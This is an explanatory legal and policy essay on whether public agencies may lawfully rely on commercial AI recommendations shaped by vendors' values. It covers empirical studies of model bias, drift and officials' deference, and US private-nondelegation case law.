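# Can public bodies lawfully rely on AI recommendations shaped by private vendors' values?

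## What is decided when a public body uses a commercial AI model?

Public bodies in the United States and Europe increasingly use AI models that private companies build and sell. Officials use them to summarise case files, search records, draft letters and, in some programmes, recommend what to do about a particular person. The company that develops, tunes or supplies a model (the vendor) shapes its recommendations, partly through values, meaning which considerations count and how heavily. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use the powers a legislature gives them, rests on the assumption that someone with public authority makes such choices and can answer for them in court. The legal question is whether a public body that relies on a vendor's model has given away, perhaps without noticing, a choice that the legislature entrusted to it.

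The question matters only where the law gives the public body discretion. If a statute grants a bus pass to everyone over 65, a model can only get the applicant's age right or wrong. In a discretionary decision, the law allows several outcomes, and something other than the statute has to determine which one the public body chooses.

The US government publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the latest edition, which covers 2025, lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", a label that brings extra risk controls. The previous edition listed 1,757, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, and only 1,818 of the uses in the latest edition had reached deployment or a pilot. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses. Government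 Executive (2026) found that common purposes in both high-impact and low-impact programmes included summarising text, predictive modelling and chatbots.

These totals don't measure the problem well. They cover every kind of AI, including systems unrelated to commercial language models, but omit much commercial AI. OMB, the White House budget office that collects the inventory, says in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) that agencies need not list each use of an off-the-shelf product unless the use is high-impact. For other uses, they only certify that such uses exist. The inventory is also limited to federal agencies, so it excludes US state and European authorities.

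### An emergency housing grant

Suppose Congress gives a federal agency money for emergency housing grants and directs it to pay those "in greatest need", and an authority in an EU member state must follow the same instruction. One grant remains and two people have applied. On a ten-point scale, applicant A scores 9 for the severity of their situation and 2 for time waiting. Applicant B scores 6 for severity and 10 for time waiting. The agency multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results for each applicant.

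| Weight on severity | Weight on waiting | A's total | B's total | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 6.8 | A |

Each applicant's details are the same in both rows. The result flips at a severity weight of 8/11 (about 0.73). Congress wrote no weights into the statute, which leaves the question of who chose them.

The ranking involves three kinds of question. How likely A is to be sleeping outside within a month is a factual prediction, and records of past cases can show whether a model makes such predictions well. Whether "need" in the statute includes waiting time is a question of legal interpretation. If a court held that "need" means only severity, waiting time would get no weight and A would rank first. If waiting time does count, how much it should count against severity is a value choice that facts alone do not settle.

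In practice the kinds overlap. A's 9 rests partly on a forecast of harm and partly on somebody's view of how many points a sick child should add compared with an eviction notice. Even the length of the scale, which a technician could easily take for a formatting detail, can change the result. If a waiting score of 10 stands for two years instead of one, both waiting scores halve, and A wins by 6.6 to 5.7 under the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that had favoured B.

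The example is also simplified in that a language model that reads two case files and recommends B has no 0.7 stored anywhere. (Engineers call a model's billions of internal numbers its "weights", but none of those is the weight on severity.) The weighting is implicit in the pattern of many recommendations, and an analyst could estimate it by giving the model pairs of invented applicants and noting where the preference flips. The pattern may shift with the wording of the request or the order of the files. It may not be a weighted sum at all, since a model might in effect put anyone sleeping outside first and consider waiting time only afterwards.

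It can be hard to say who made the choice. Congress did not. The agency did only if it adopted a policy on the point, and the caseworker did only if they weighed the two files. The vendor's staff shaped the pattern, but most likely none of them thought about housing grants. Caputo uses "responsibility scrutability" to mean whether outsiders can identify the official or institution responsible for an action, and here they would struggle to do so.

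Human caseworkers also carry implicit weights that Congress did not choose, so an argument against using a model cannot rest only on its hidden weights. But a caseworker holds a public post, works under the agency's policies and can be asked about the file. Caseworkers also differ from one another, whereas a single model applies the same pattern in every office that uses it. This makes decisions more consistent, which is valuable in a grants programme, but it also means that a slant one caseworker would have applied to a few dozen families can affect every family in the programme.

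### Where the vendor's judgment enters

The vendor's influence begins with training data. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and other documents, and the vendor decides what to collect, what to filter out and what to repeat. If most of the material on homelessness comes from American sources, the model's recommendations to a housing authority in Lisbon may reflect American assumptions.

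After the initial training, the vendor tunes the model with further training that shapes how it answers, what it favours and what it refuses. Typically the vendor supplies examples of good answers, has people or other models compare alternative answers under its instructions, and adjusts the model towards the answers that score well. This pushes the model towards the kind of answer the raters consistently prefer, such as answers that dwell on vulnerability or answers that stress equal treatment and taking turns. Experiments are needed to establish how far this changes recommendations in practice.

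Vendors also write behaviour specifications, which set out how their models should behave and which values they should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec is a prominent example. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Spec also ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the Spec was still the only source of "root-level" instructions, which no customer can override.

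In this ranking, a housing agency is a developer if it builds the application and a user if someone else does. The legislature has no rank of its own. Apart from root-level rules against breaking the law, the statute affects the model's answer only to the extent that someone at the agency writes it, and the agency's interpretation of it, into the instructions.

That still leaves the agency a good deal of control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The problem arises when the agency's instructions omit something, because OpenAI wants its models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). An agency creates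 such a situation when it pastes the words "greatest need" into a request and asks for a ranking. The new Spec warns, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". On a generous reading, a model that followed the Spec well would report that the statute leaves the weights open and ask the official to set them. But OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so an agency has to test how a model behaves rather than infer it from the document.

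Some of the vendor's aims also serve its own interests rather than the public's. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* included among its goals protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. That goal is reasonable for a company, but it is not part of a housing agency's mandate.

Other vendors start from different premises. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Microsoft's AI division published a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026 that will guide its model development from 2027. The code's guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's Spec, which sets out rules of action. No one could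 derive a weight for severity from any of this. Values this general affect a ranking only after the vendor has turned them into many training examples and ratings, and readers cannot tell from a published specification how that translation turned out.

Values can also enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The vendor may write one, a contractor may add to it, and the public body can write its own. This gives the agency a chance to make the value choice itself. If it adopts weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as its policy and has ordinary software do the arithmetic, the weights are the agency's own, even though the model may still supply the scores. If it writes only "rank these applicants by need", the agency has not chosen the weights.

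A vendor's usage policy restricts what customers may use the model for by contract, rather than by shaping the model's answers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers as well as direct buyers. It sets additional requirements for high-risk uses. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, and its real-time safeguards may block particular outputs. The company therefore has some say over which public tasks its model performs, and on what conditions.

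Vendors' policies and models both change. Anthropic rewrites its usage policy every year, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gave customers five weeks' notice of the latest text. If a new version of the model moved the implicit weight on severity from 0.70 to 0.75, A would overtake B by 7.25 to 7.0, even though no one at the agency had changed anything. Caputo argues that some updates amount to amending the rule that a system applies, and proposes a "material-model-change trigger" to specify when an agency must go through a new legal procedure. An agency could also address this problem with a contract that keeps its version of the model fixed.

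### Advice and decision

A decision changes somebody's legal position, as when B receives a grant and A receives a refusal. Advice leaves the official free to decide otherwise. Public bodies have long taken advice from doctors, engineers and consultants, and a surveyor who reports on a building is not thought to have exercised the power to condemn it. In the housing case, an official signs the letter, so formally the model only advises.

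The signature does not show whether the caseworker decided anything, though. A caseworker who sees the line "fund B" and approves four hundred such lines in a morning is rubber-stamping, which means formally approving a recommendation without examining it. A caseworker who sees both sets of scores and a note that the order flips at 0.73, and who must write down why waiting deserves the weight it gets, has decided something.

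A model can also influence a decision without recommending anything. A summary that opens with A's illness and leaves B's long wait to the last line already gives the illness more weight, and an official who reads only the summary cannot tell. US federal policy partly covers this, because it classes a use of AI as high-impact when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, regardless of who signs the decision.

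### How courts review such decisions

In the United States, a disappointed applicant can usually ask a federal court to review an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, but the court does not decide who deserves the grant. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", and that courts then check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record, even where they cannot judge whether the outcome was correct. The agency must have actually acted on those reasons, so lawyers cannot supply better ones afterwards. This check is called arbitrary-and-capricious review, and an agency that fails it normally has to decide again. Courts decide questions of law themselves, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading of its statute. A court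 would therefore decide whether "need" includes waiting, and the agency would decide how much waiting should count, provided that it can explain its choice.

Europe has two layers of courts, national and EU. A national housing authority answers to its country's administrative courts, which follow national rules of procedure and vary in how closely they review decisions. Where EU law applies, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy, and a national judge can refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, whose answer is binding. The EU's courts directly review the acts of EU institutions and agencies. They can annul an act for lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the law or misuse of powers. Where the institution had to make a complex assessment, they generally intervene only if it made a manifest error,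 but they require it to have examined the relevant facts carefully and impartially and stated its reasons. EU law may not cover all of a purely national housing scheme, but EU data protection rules will still govern the automated handling of applicants' files.

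## Do vendors' values change recommendations, and do officials follow them?

The worry about vendors' values has legal force only if the choice of model affects who gets what and officials act on the model's recommendations at least some of the time. Experiments support the first condition fairly well, though they don't show that any vendor intended the differences between models. The evidence on whether officials act on the recommendations is thinner, and a good part of it suggests that they don't.

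### Different models, same case

The experiment closest to the housing-grant example used homelessness records from St. Louis. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models ten pairs of household profiles. For each pair, the model had to send one household to transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, and the other to an emergency shelter. Each model answered ten times per pair. In one version, the models saw only a forecast of how likely each household was to become homeless again within two years. This version isolates a value choice, because the scarce place can go to the household more at risk or to the one more likely to stay housed.

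GPT-3.5 chose the higher-risk household about 94% of the time. The other seven models all tended to choose the lower-risk household, including two versions of GPT-4, the same vendor's successor to GPT-3.5. An agency that upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have reversed its priorities. Homelessness services in the United States officially put the most vulnerable first, so most of the models also tended to go against public policy. The prompt included the fact that providers decide by need and available resources, but not which kind of household should come first.

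The same team then tried a task closer to real casework. Two small open models compared households from 1,584 actual assessments, two at a time, and an algorithm turned the answers into a full ranking. The team ran the whole process twice. The correlation between the two rankings of the same households was between 0.13 and 0.25 for one model and between 0.03 and 0.48 for the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Neither model's rankings correlated much with the vulnerability scores that St. Louis uses.

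The models' rankings didn't match caseworkers' decisions well either. Among single adults, the official score ranked a household that had received intensive help above one that had not 69% of the time. The better model did so 62% of the time and the other about 52%, where chance would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models did much better than chance. Caseworkers' decisions also depended on which housing was free that week, so no ranking could have predicted them closely.

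A ranking that changes order on every run is random and doesn't express anyone's values, which is a different defect from a vendor's bias. The models also had seven or eight billion parameters and are much weaker than what vendors now sell. They were chosen because confidential files could not leave the researchers' own machines.

In a follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of inconsistency. A model can contradict itself within one run, by putting A before B, B before C and C before A. It can also produce a different ranking when run again. Across three sets of homelessness records and one of emergency-room patients, Llama produced the fewest contradictions within a run. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs, but it contradicted itself the most of the three models in three of the four sets. Neither measure would detect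 a bias that a model applied consistently.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, found something closer to a consistent leaning in stronger models. Polish disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care from someone else, and a finding of need can bring the family substantial support. The regulation's test is whether the person can meet their "basic life needs" without help. The researchers gave fictional files on people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models from five vendors, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

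On average, physicians granted the entitlement in 3.7 of their ten cases, psychologists in 5.4 and the models in 3.6. The two professions rated the applicants' functioning about equally. In interviews, most psychologists counted emotional, social and communication needs as basic, while most physicians thought of eating, washing, dressing and moving about. Most of the models defined basic needs as the physicians did. The averages are rough because there were only 35 human volunteers, but they suggest that an agency could try several vendors and still get the same contestable reading of its statute.

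Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested models on a decision similar to awarding a grant, though with private money. The models received one start-up pitch and decided whether to fund it and how much to give. Only the founder's name and university varied, over 5,400 calls per model. How much a degree from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua should count is partly a prediction and partly a value choice, and Facchini takes no position on whether a premium is fair.

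| Vendor | Model and test date | Share funded | Average extra for an elite degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, September 2025 | 100% | €16,950 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, September 2026 | 100% | €12,966 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026 | 97% | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, September 2025 | 100% | €32,141 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, September 2026 | 100% | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, September 2025 | 59% | €31,421 |
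| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, September 2026 | 74% | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Large (2024 edition), September 2025 | 100% | €24,084 |
| Mistral | Large (2025 edition), September 2026 | 100% | €19,691 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 100% | €36,709 |

Every model gave more to founders from elite universities, so changing vendor would have changed the size of the premium but not removed it. The premium varied by a factor of almost six among the models tested in September 2026. Whether founders got any funding also depended on the model. In September 2025, three of the four models funded every founder, while the fourth turned away about two in five with the same pitch.

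The choice of model also affects what officials read before they decide. US agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and some now use language models to sort them. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models classify 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. All four distinguished support from opposition with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, and for 78% they produced three or four different themes. Changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did. Some of the disagreement came from using different words for similar themes, but it persisted after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings.

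### When the model changes under the agency

Facchini's results also show that a model's successor can treat applicants differently. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities only slightly more often than others (a gap of 7 percentage points) but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them far more often (33 points) but gave them only about €9,000 more. An agency that checked only for unequal amounts, because that was the old model's main disparity, would have missed the new model's larger gap in who got funded. All four successors differed from their predecessors in their overall pattern of effects. However, only OpenAI's two models were run on the same day, so for the other three pairs the effect of changing models can't be separated from that of the year between runs.

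A model can change while its name stays the same. Facchini sent GPT-4.1 an identical prompt, under the same dated version name, in September 2025 and September 2026. The premium for an elite degree fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for French names disappeared. Together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect's change passed the strictest test, so the result supports a change in the overall pattern but not the claim that any particular bias shrank. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or had substituted another one.

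Other work also reports changes in model behaviour over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model whose recorded version never changed, yet one component of its moral judgments halved over seven weeks while another stayed the same to three decimal places. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The vendor can point that name at updated versions, so this result is less surprising than a change in a fixed version.

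Not every model's answers drift over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that when Claude models received the same prompts two to four weeks apart, 97.5% to 98.8% of their answers matched. A GPT model repeated its answers only 85.6% of the time within days, so a changed answer does not necessarily mean the model was updated. In Facchini's study, three of the six models tested in September 2026 showed no reliable change five weeks later, while Claude Fable 5.1's premium for elite degrees rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations.

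Agencies have little control over when a model becomes unavailable. Facchini tested four models in 2025. By the following September, the vendors had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The notice that vendors promised ranged from none to six months.

### Whose values are they?

None of this proves that a vendor meant its model to favour anyone. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to link values to vendors. The researchers wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). On more than 70,000 of the requests, most of the models diverged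 substantially.

When the models diverged, some differences followed a pattern by vendor. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. But on social equity and justice, which matters more to a benefits office, the models did not differ consistently by vendor. OpenAI's five models often disagreed, although OpenAI had trained them all to follow the same behaviour specification. Zhang and colleagues name the original training data, the tuning data and the specifications as possible sources of the vendor patterns, but their method can't separate the three. They also designed the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the totals don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary casework.

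To separate the sources, researchers would have to compare a model before and after tuning, as Wodziński and colleagues propose for the disability cases. If the narrow reading of "basic life needs" were already present before tuning, it would probably come from medical writing on the web, and the vendor would only have left it in place. A court might care about that difference, but the applicant would get the same result either way, and the board would still not have chosen the reading.

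Human officials' decisions vary too, and any fair comparison with AI has to account for that. The Polish physicians and psychologists differed more from each other than the models did from the physicians. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) reviews two influential studies of US immigration courts, which reported large disparities in asylum grant rates within and between courts. One of them, *Refugee Roulette*, argued that in many cases the most important moment is when a clerk randomly assigns the file to an officer or judge. According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), studies have found that people's answers about who should receive a kidney are diverse and unstable.

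Models may still differ from officials in a consistent direction. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older model, a simulated appeal that earlier researchers had tried on judges and law students. Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent more than the judges did and gave less weight to how sympathetic the defendant was. Whether that is an improvement depends on what discretion is for. In child welfare, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) concludes that models do not replicate how caseworkers reach decisions, which involves discussion, procedure and repeated revision. The practitioners on the research team nevertheless saw value in models that pick out important signals from long case files.

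### How far can an agency override the defaults?

Most of these experiments tested models that had not been told what to value. An agency can tell a model this in the system prompt or the request, and doing so affects the values it expresses. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) asked ten models to argue as particular people. A model leant towards national safety when arguing as a security official and towards privacy when arguing as a civil-rights activist. Plain instructions about which value to favour also worked on the two models that received them, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), short replies scored 0.83 for how well they expressed the desired value when the instructions named it, up from 0.57. The instructions had less effect on conformity than on values such as security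 and achievement.

Expressing a value in an argument is easier than applying it to a case, however, and steering has known limits. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) presented models with moral views at varying distances from their own. Models moved towards nearby views but adopted views beyond a certain distance much less, and that distance differed by model. If official instructions work the same way, steering will be weakest where an agency's statute departs furthest from the model's default, which is where the agency most needs it. The models in the experiment received suggestions rather than orders, so a firm instruction may work better.

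Steering can also have unintended effects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that models can be easier to push one way than the other, and its own paired tests are designed to detect cases where pressure backfires. Facchini cites an experiment by Tanlamai and colleagues in which an instruction to ignore discrimination-related content could widen a racial gap. An agency that adds a sentence about fairness to its system prompt therefore can't assume the results have become fairer.

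The sorting of public comments best shows how much detailed instructions achieve in government work. Najera and colleagues gave the four models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up for the same comments. Full agreement among the models rose from 1.4% of comments to 30%, and the share of comments with three or four competing themes fell from 78% to 12%. But the choice of model still mattered a good deal, since agreement with human labels on the main argument ranged from 41% for one model to 70% for another.

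These experiments show that instructions usually shift a model's output in the intended direction, but none shows a model consistently applying an exact weighting, such as 0.7 for severity and 0.3 for waiting time, across a whole caseload.

### Do officials follow the advice?

A slanted recommendation does little harm unless officials follow it. Researchers distinguish two ways they might do so: automation bias, which means following the machine too readily, even against other evidence, and selective adherence, which means following it when it fits what one already thought. *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) explains why either could occur among front-line officials. Studies in aviation and health care have found automation bias, and research on confirmation bias shows that people stick to conclusions they already prefer. The distinction matters here because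 automation bias lets the vendor's values displace the official's, whereas under selective adherence the official's own leaning prevails and the recommendation makes it seem objective.

Most later work starts from experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc first circulated in March 2021 and published in 2023 as *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They found no automation bias in any of their three studies. In the second, with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who were not significantly more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied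 on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made officials unusually wary.

Later work has not settled the matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with a similar sample of the general public and found the cadets less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training helps, although cadets also differ from the public in other ways. The study also found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce the opposite error of distrusting algorithms too much.

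Studies of officials at work mostly find them using their own judgment. Snow, in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, interviewed front-line staff who had algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own view, fewer ignored it, and few deferred to it. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, collect similar cases, including a system in Valencia that flags irregularities in public procurement and lets civil servants override its alerts. Interviews are weak evidence on this question because few officials will describe themselves as rubber-stamping. The Valencia case also doesn't establish how often civil servants use their power to override alerts.

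Advice can influence a decision even when nobody defers to it. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kube and others, who asked 458 lay people to choose between the same pairs of St. Louis households. Only some participants saw risk scores. Seeing the scores made undecided people more likely to help the lower-risk household and strengthened whichever priority a person already had. The scores did not recommend either household, so the result is some evidence that a summary's emphasis can also sway a decision, though the participants were not caseworkers.

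None of these studies gave civil servants a fluent written recommendation from a current language model. Plausible written reasons may persuade officials more than a score alone, or they may give careful officials more to disagree with. Workload probably matters too, since officials with heavy caseloads have less time to disagree than participants in an experiment. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* still lists automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI, and calls for more research on how to manage them.

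An agency's approval rate alone can't show how often a model changes decisions. Suppose that caseworkers approve 95% of its recommendations. If they would have reached the recommended result without the model in 93% of cases, it changed at least 2% of decisions. If they would have done so in only 70%, it changed at least 25%. Even a 2% change would affect 200 people in a programme with 10,000 applicants. To measure the effect, the agency would need some caseworkers to decide a sample of files before they see the recommendations.

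## Does the US Constitution bar reliance on a private vendor's model?

A federal agency whose caseworkers approve nearly everything a vendor's model recommends is probably not violating the US Constitution. The private nondelegation doctrine, which bars private parties from wielding governmental power without government supervision, comes closest to forbidding the practice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the doctrine can apply whether Congress, the President or an agency hands over the power. It could therefore apply to a housing agency that bought a model on its own initiative. But the Supreme Court has allowed private parties to advise as long as the government decides, and it attaches little importance to how carefully the government considers the advice.

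### From coal wages to telephone charges

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers negotiate maximum hours and minimum wages with the miners and impose those terms on their smaller competitors.

Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority and surveillance. The boards still represented companies with money at stake, and choosing a minimum price is plainly a policy decision, but under the new law a proposal had no legal force until the agency acted on it.

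In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied both precedents to a private company's forecasts. Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural and low-income customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is responsible for the fund, and the private company, a nonprofit, administers it.

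Every quarter, the company adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts and estimates what the subsidy programmes will cost. It reports the cost estimate to the FCC at least 60 days before the quarter starts and the revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the figures, revises them if necessary, divides projected costs by projected revenue and publishes the resulting percentage. It then has 14 days to make further changes, after which its regulations treat the percentage as approved. Each carrier owes that percentage of its projected revenue.

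In the first quarter of 2022 the figure was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting $10 million in covered revenue owed $2.52 million. If the company had estimated costs 10% higher and the FCC had accepted the estimate, the carrier would have owed about $250,000 more.

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit organisation, argued that the private company was in effect setting the charge, because its projections could become binding if the FCC said nothing. The full bench of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the regulations the same way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Supreme Court reversed 6–3. It noted that the FCC reviews the projections, turns them into a percentage and publishes it before the 14 days begin. The 14 days only give the FCC a chance to reconsider.

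The Court also found the company subordinate to the FCC more generally. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and reconsiders its actions from scratch if anyone affected asks. The company may not make policy, and it has to ask the FCC what to do if the rules are unclear or don't cover a situation.

### Does a rubber stamp count?

The challengers also argued that the FCC approved the company's figures automatically. The Supreme Court replied that it is enough if the recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It reasoned partly that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might not be paying attention. It might also have settled disagreements informally before the company published its figures, as a group of former commissioners suggested. Or the FCC's rules might define the task so closely that there is little to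 dispute.

On its face, this protects rubber-stamping, because a caseworker who approves four hundred of a model's recommendations in a morning has still given the agency's approval to each one.

An applicant could try to argue that the passage applies only to facts like those in that case. The FCC's rules specified who was eligible and how to calculate many of the subsidies, so the company was estimating the cost of choices the FCC had already made. The Court itself described the company's work as "accounting functions". A housing agency that asks a model to rank applicants by "greatest need" has not said how to weigh severity against waiting time. The company would have had to refer such a question back to the FCC, but a model can produce a ranking without flagging the question.

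*Sunshine Anthracite* is a serious obstacle to that argument. The coal boards proposed policy, and the Court still called the arrangement "unquestionably valid". In *Consumers' Research*, the Court added that it had not mattered how often the coal agency rejected the boards' advice. A narrow task may explain why an agency seldom disagrees, but these cases depend on whether the agency has the final decision. A lower court could still treat the company's lack of any policy role as important, and the Fifth Circuit has since listed that lack among the reasons for the Supreme Court's result.

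The applicant might instead challenge the statute, arguing that "in greatest need" gives the agency almost no guidance. That claim falls under the public nondelegation doctrine, which requires a statute to provide an "intelligible principle" by setting a general policy and some boundaries. The Supreme Court has found that only two statutes failed this test, both in 1935, and it has upheld instructions as loose as one to set "just and reasonable" rates. An instruction to help those in greatest need would very probably pass.

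The applicant also cannot combine the two claims. The Fifth Circuit had held that a broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional together, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the two doctrines address different wrongs, legislation by an agency and government by a private party, and coming close to one doesn't make the other worse. This closes off what may be the most natural constitutional complaint about the housing grant, that Congress left the weights unspecified and a vendor's model supplied them.

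### When the penalty comes before the review

Appeals courts disagree about whether private parties may constitutionally act first and face government review later. The cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it.

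Originally, the FTC could check the Authority's proposed rules only for consistency with the statute and existing rules. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then allowed the FTC to change or abolish the Authority's rules, and the court accepted this fix even though the Authority still drafts them. By the same reasoning, a model may draft a decision if someone at the agency can reject the draft because they disagree with how the model weighed the relevant factors.

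The courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority decides whom to investigate, search, fine and sue, although it contracts out much of the work. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held these powers unconstitutional in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Judge Duncan, 2026). Anyone the Authority penalises can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, but the penalty applies immediately unless one of them suspends it. In one case, the Authority's investigators searched a trailer where a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance. The vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. The administrative law judge upheld the penalty and the FTC declined to review it.

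Other people settle before any official has examined the case, and the FTC has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction. Duncan contrasted this with the telephone charges, where the private company's figures had no effect until the FCC adopted them.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the same enforcement powers in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that the challengers had attacked the statute as a whole, so they had to show that it had no valid application. The court considered the Authority's internal sanctions a valid application because an administrative law judge, and potentially the FTC, can review them. It added that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before any enforcement action. Duncan answered that an agency can't use a rule to change how Congress divided powers in the statute.

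That last disagreement would usually matter less for AI. Congress gave the Authority its powers, whereas an agency that has chosen to use a vendor's model can normally add an approval step without asking Congress. The dispute about timing applies directly to AI, because an automated refusal can take effect before an official reviews it.

Both sides of the horseracing dispute have asked the Supreme Court for review. On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and its fellow challengers petitioned against the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government has petitioned against the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Both petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, the date of the Congressional Research Service briefing, and no later order on either is confirmed. The Court had put an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's ruling on hold in October 2024, according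 to *Racing on the Emergency Docket* by the law firm Jenner & Block. That hold was temporary and did not decide who was right.

### Deciders with something to gain

*Carter Coal* also rested on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Court objected that the coal producers' interests could conflict with those of the competitors they regulated. This objection to bias is separate from the objection that a private body lacks supervision.

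Courts want evidence of the conflict. In the horseracing case, the challengers argued that several of the Authority's board and committee members had professional and financial ties to the industry. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because the statute barred people with various conflicts of interest from those posts, and because the challengers had offered only biographical details, which didn't prove a financial stake.

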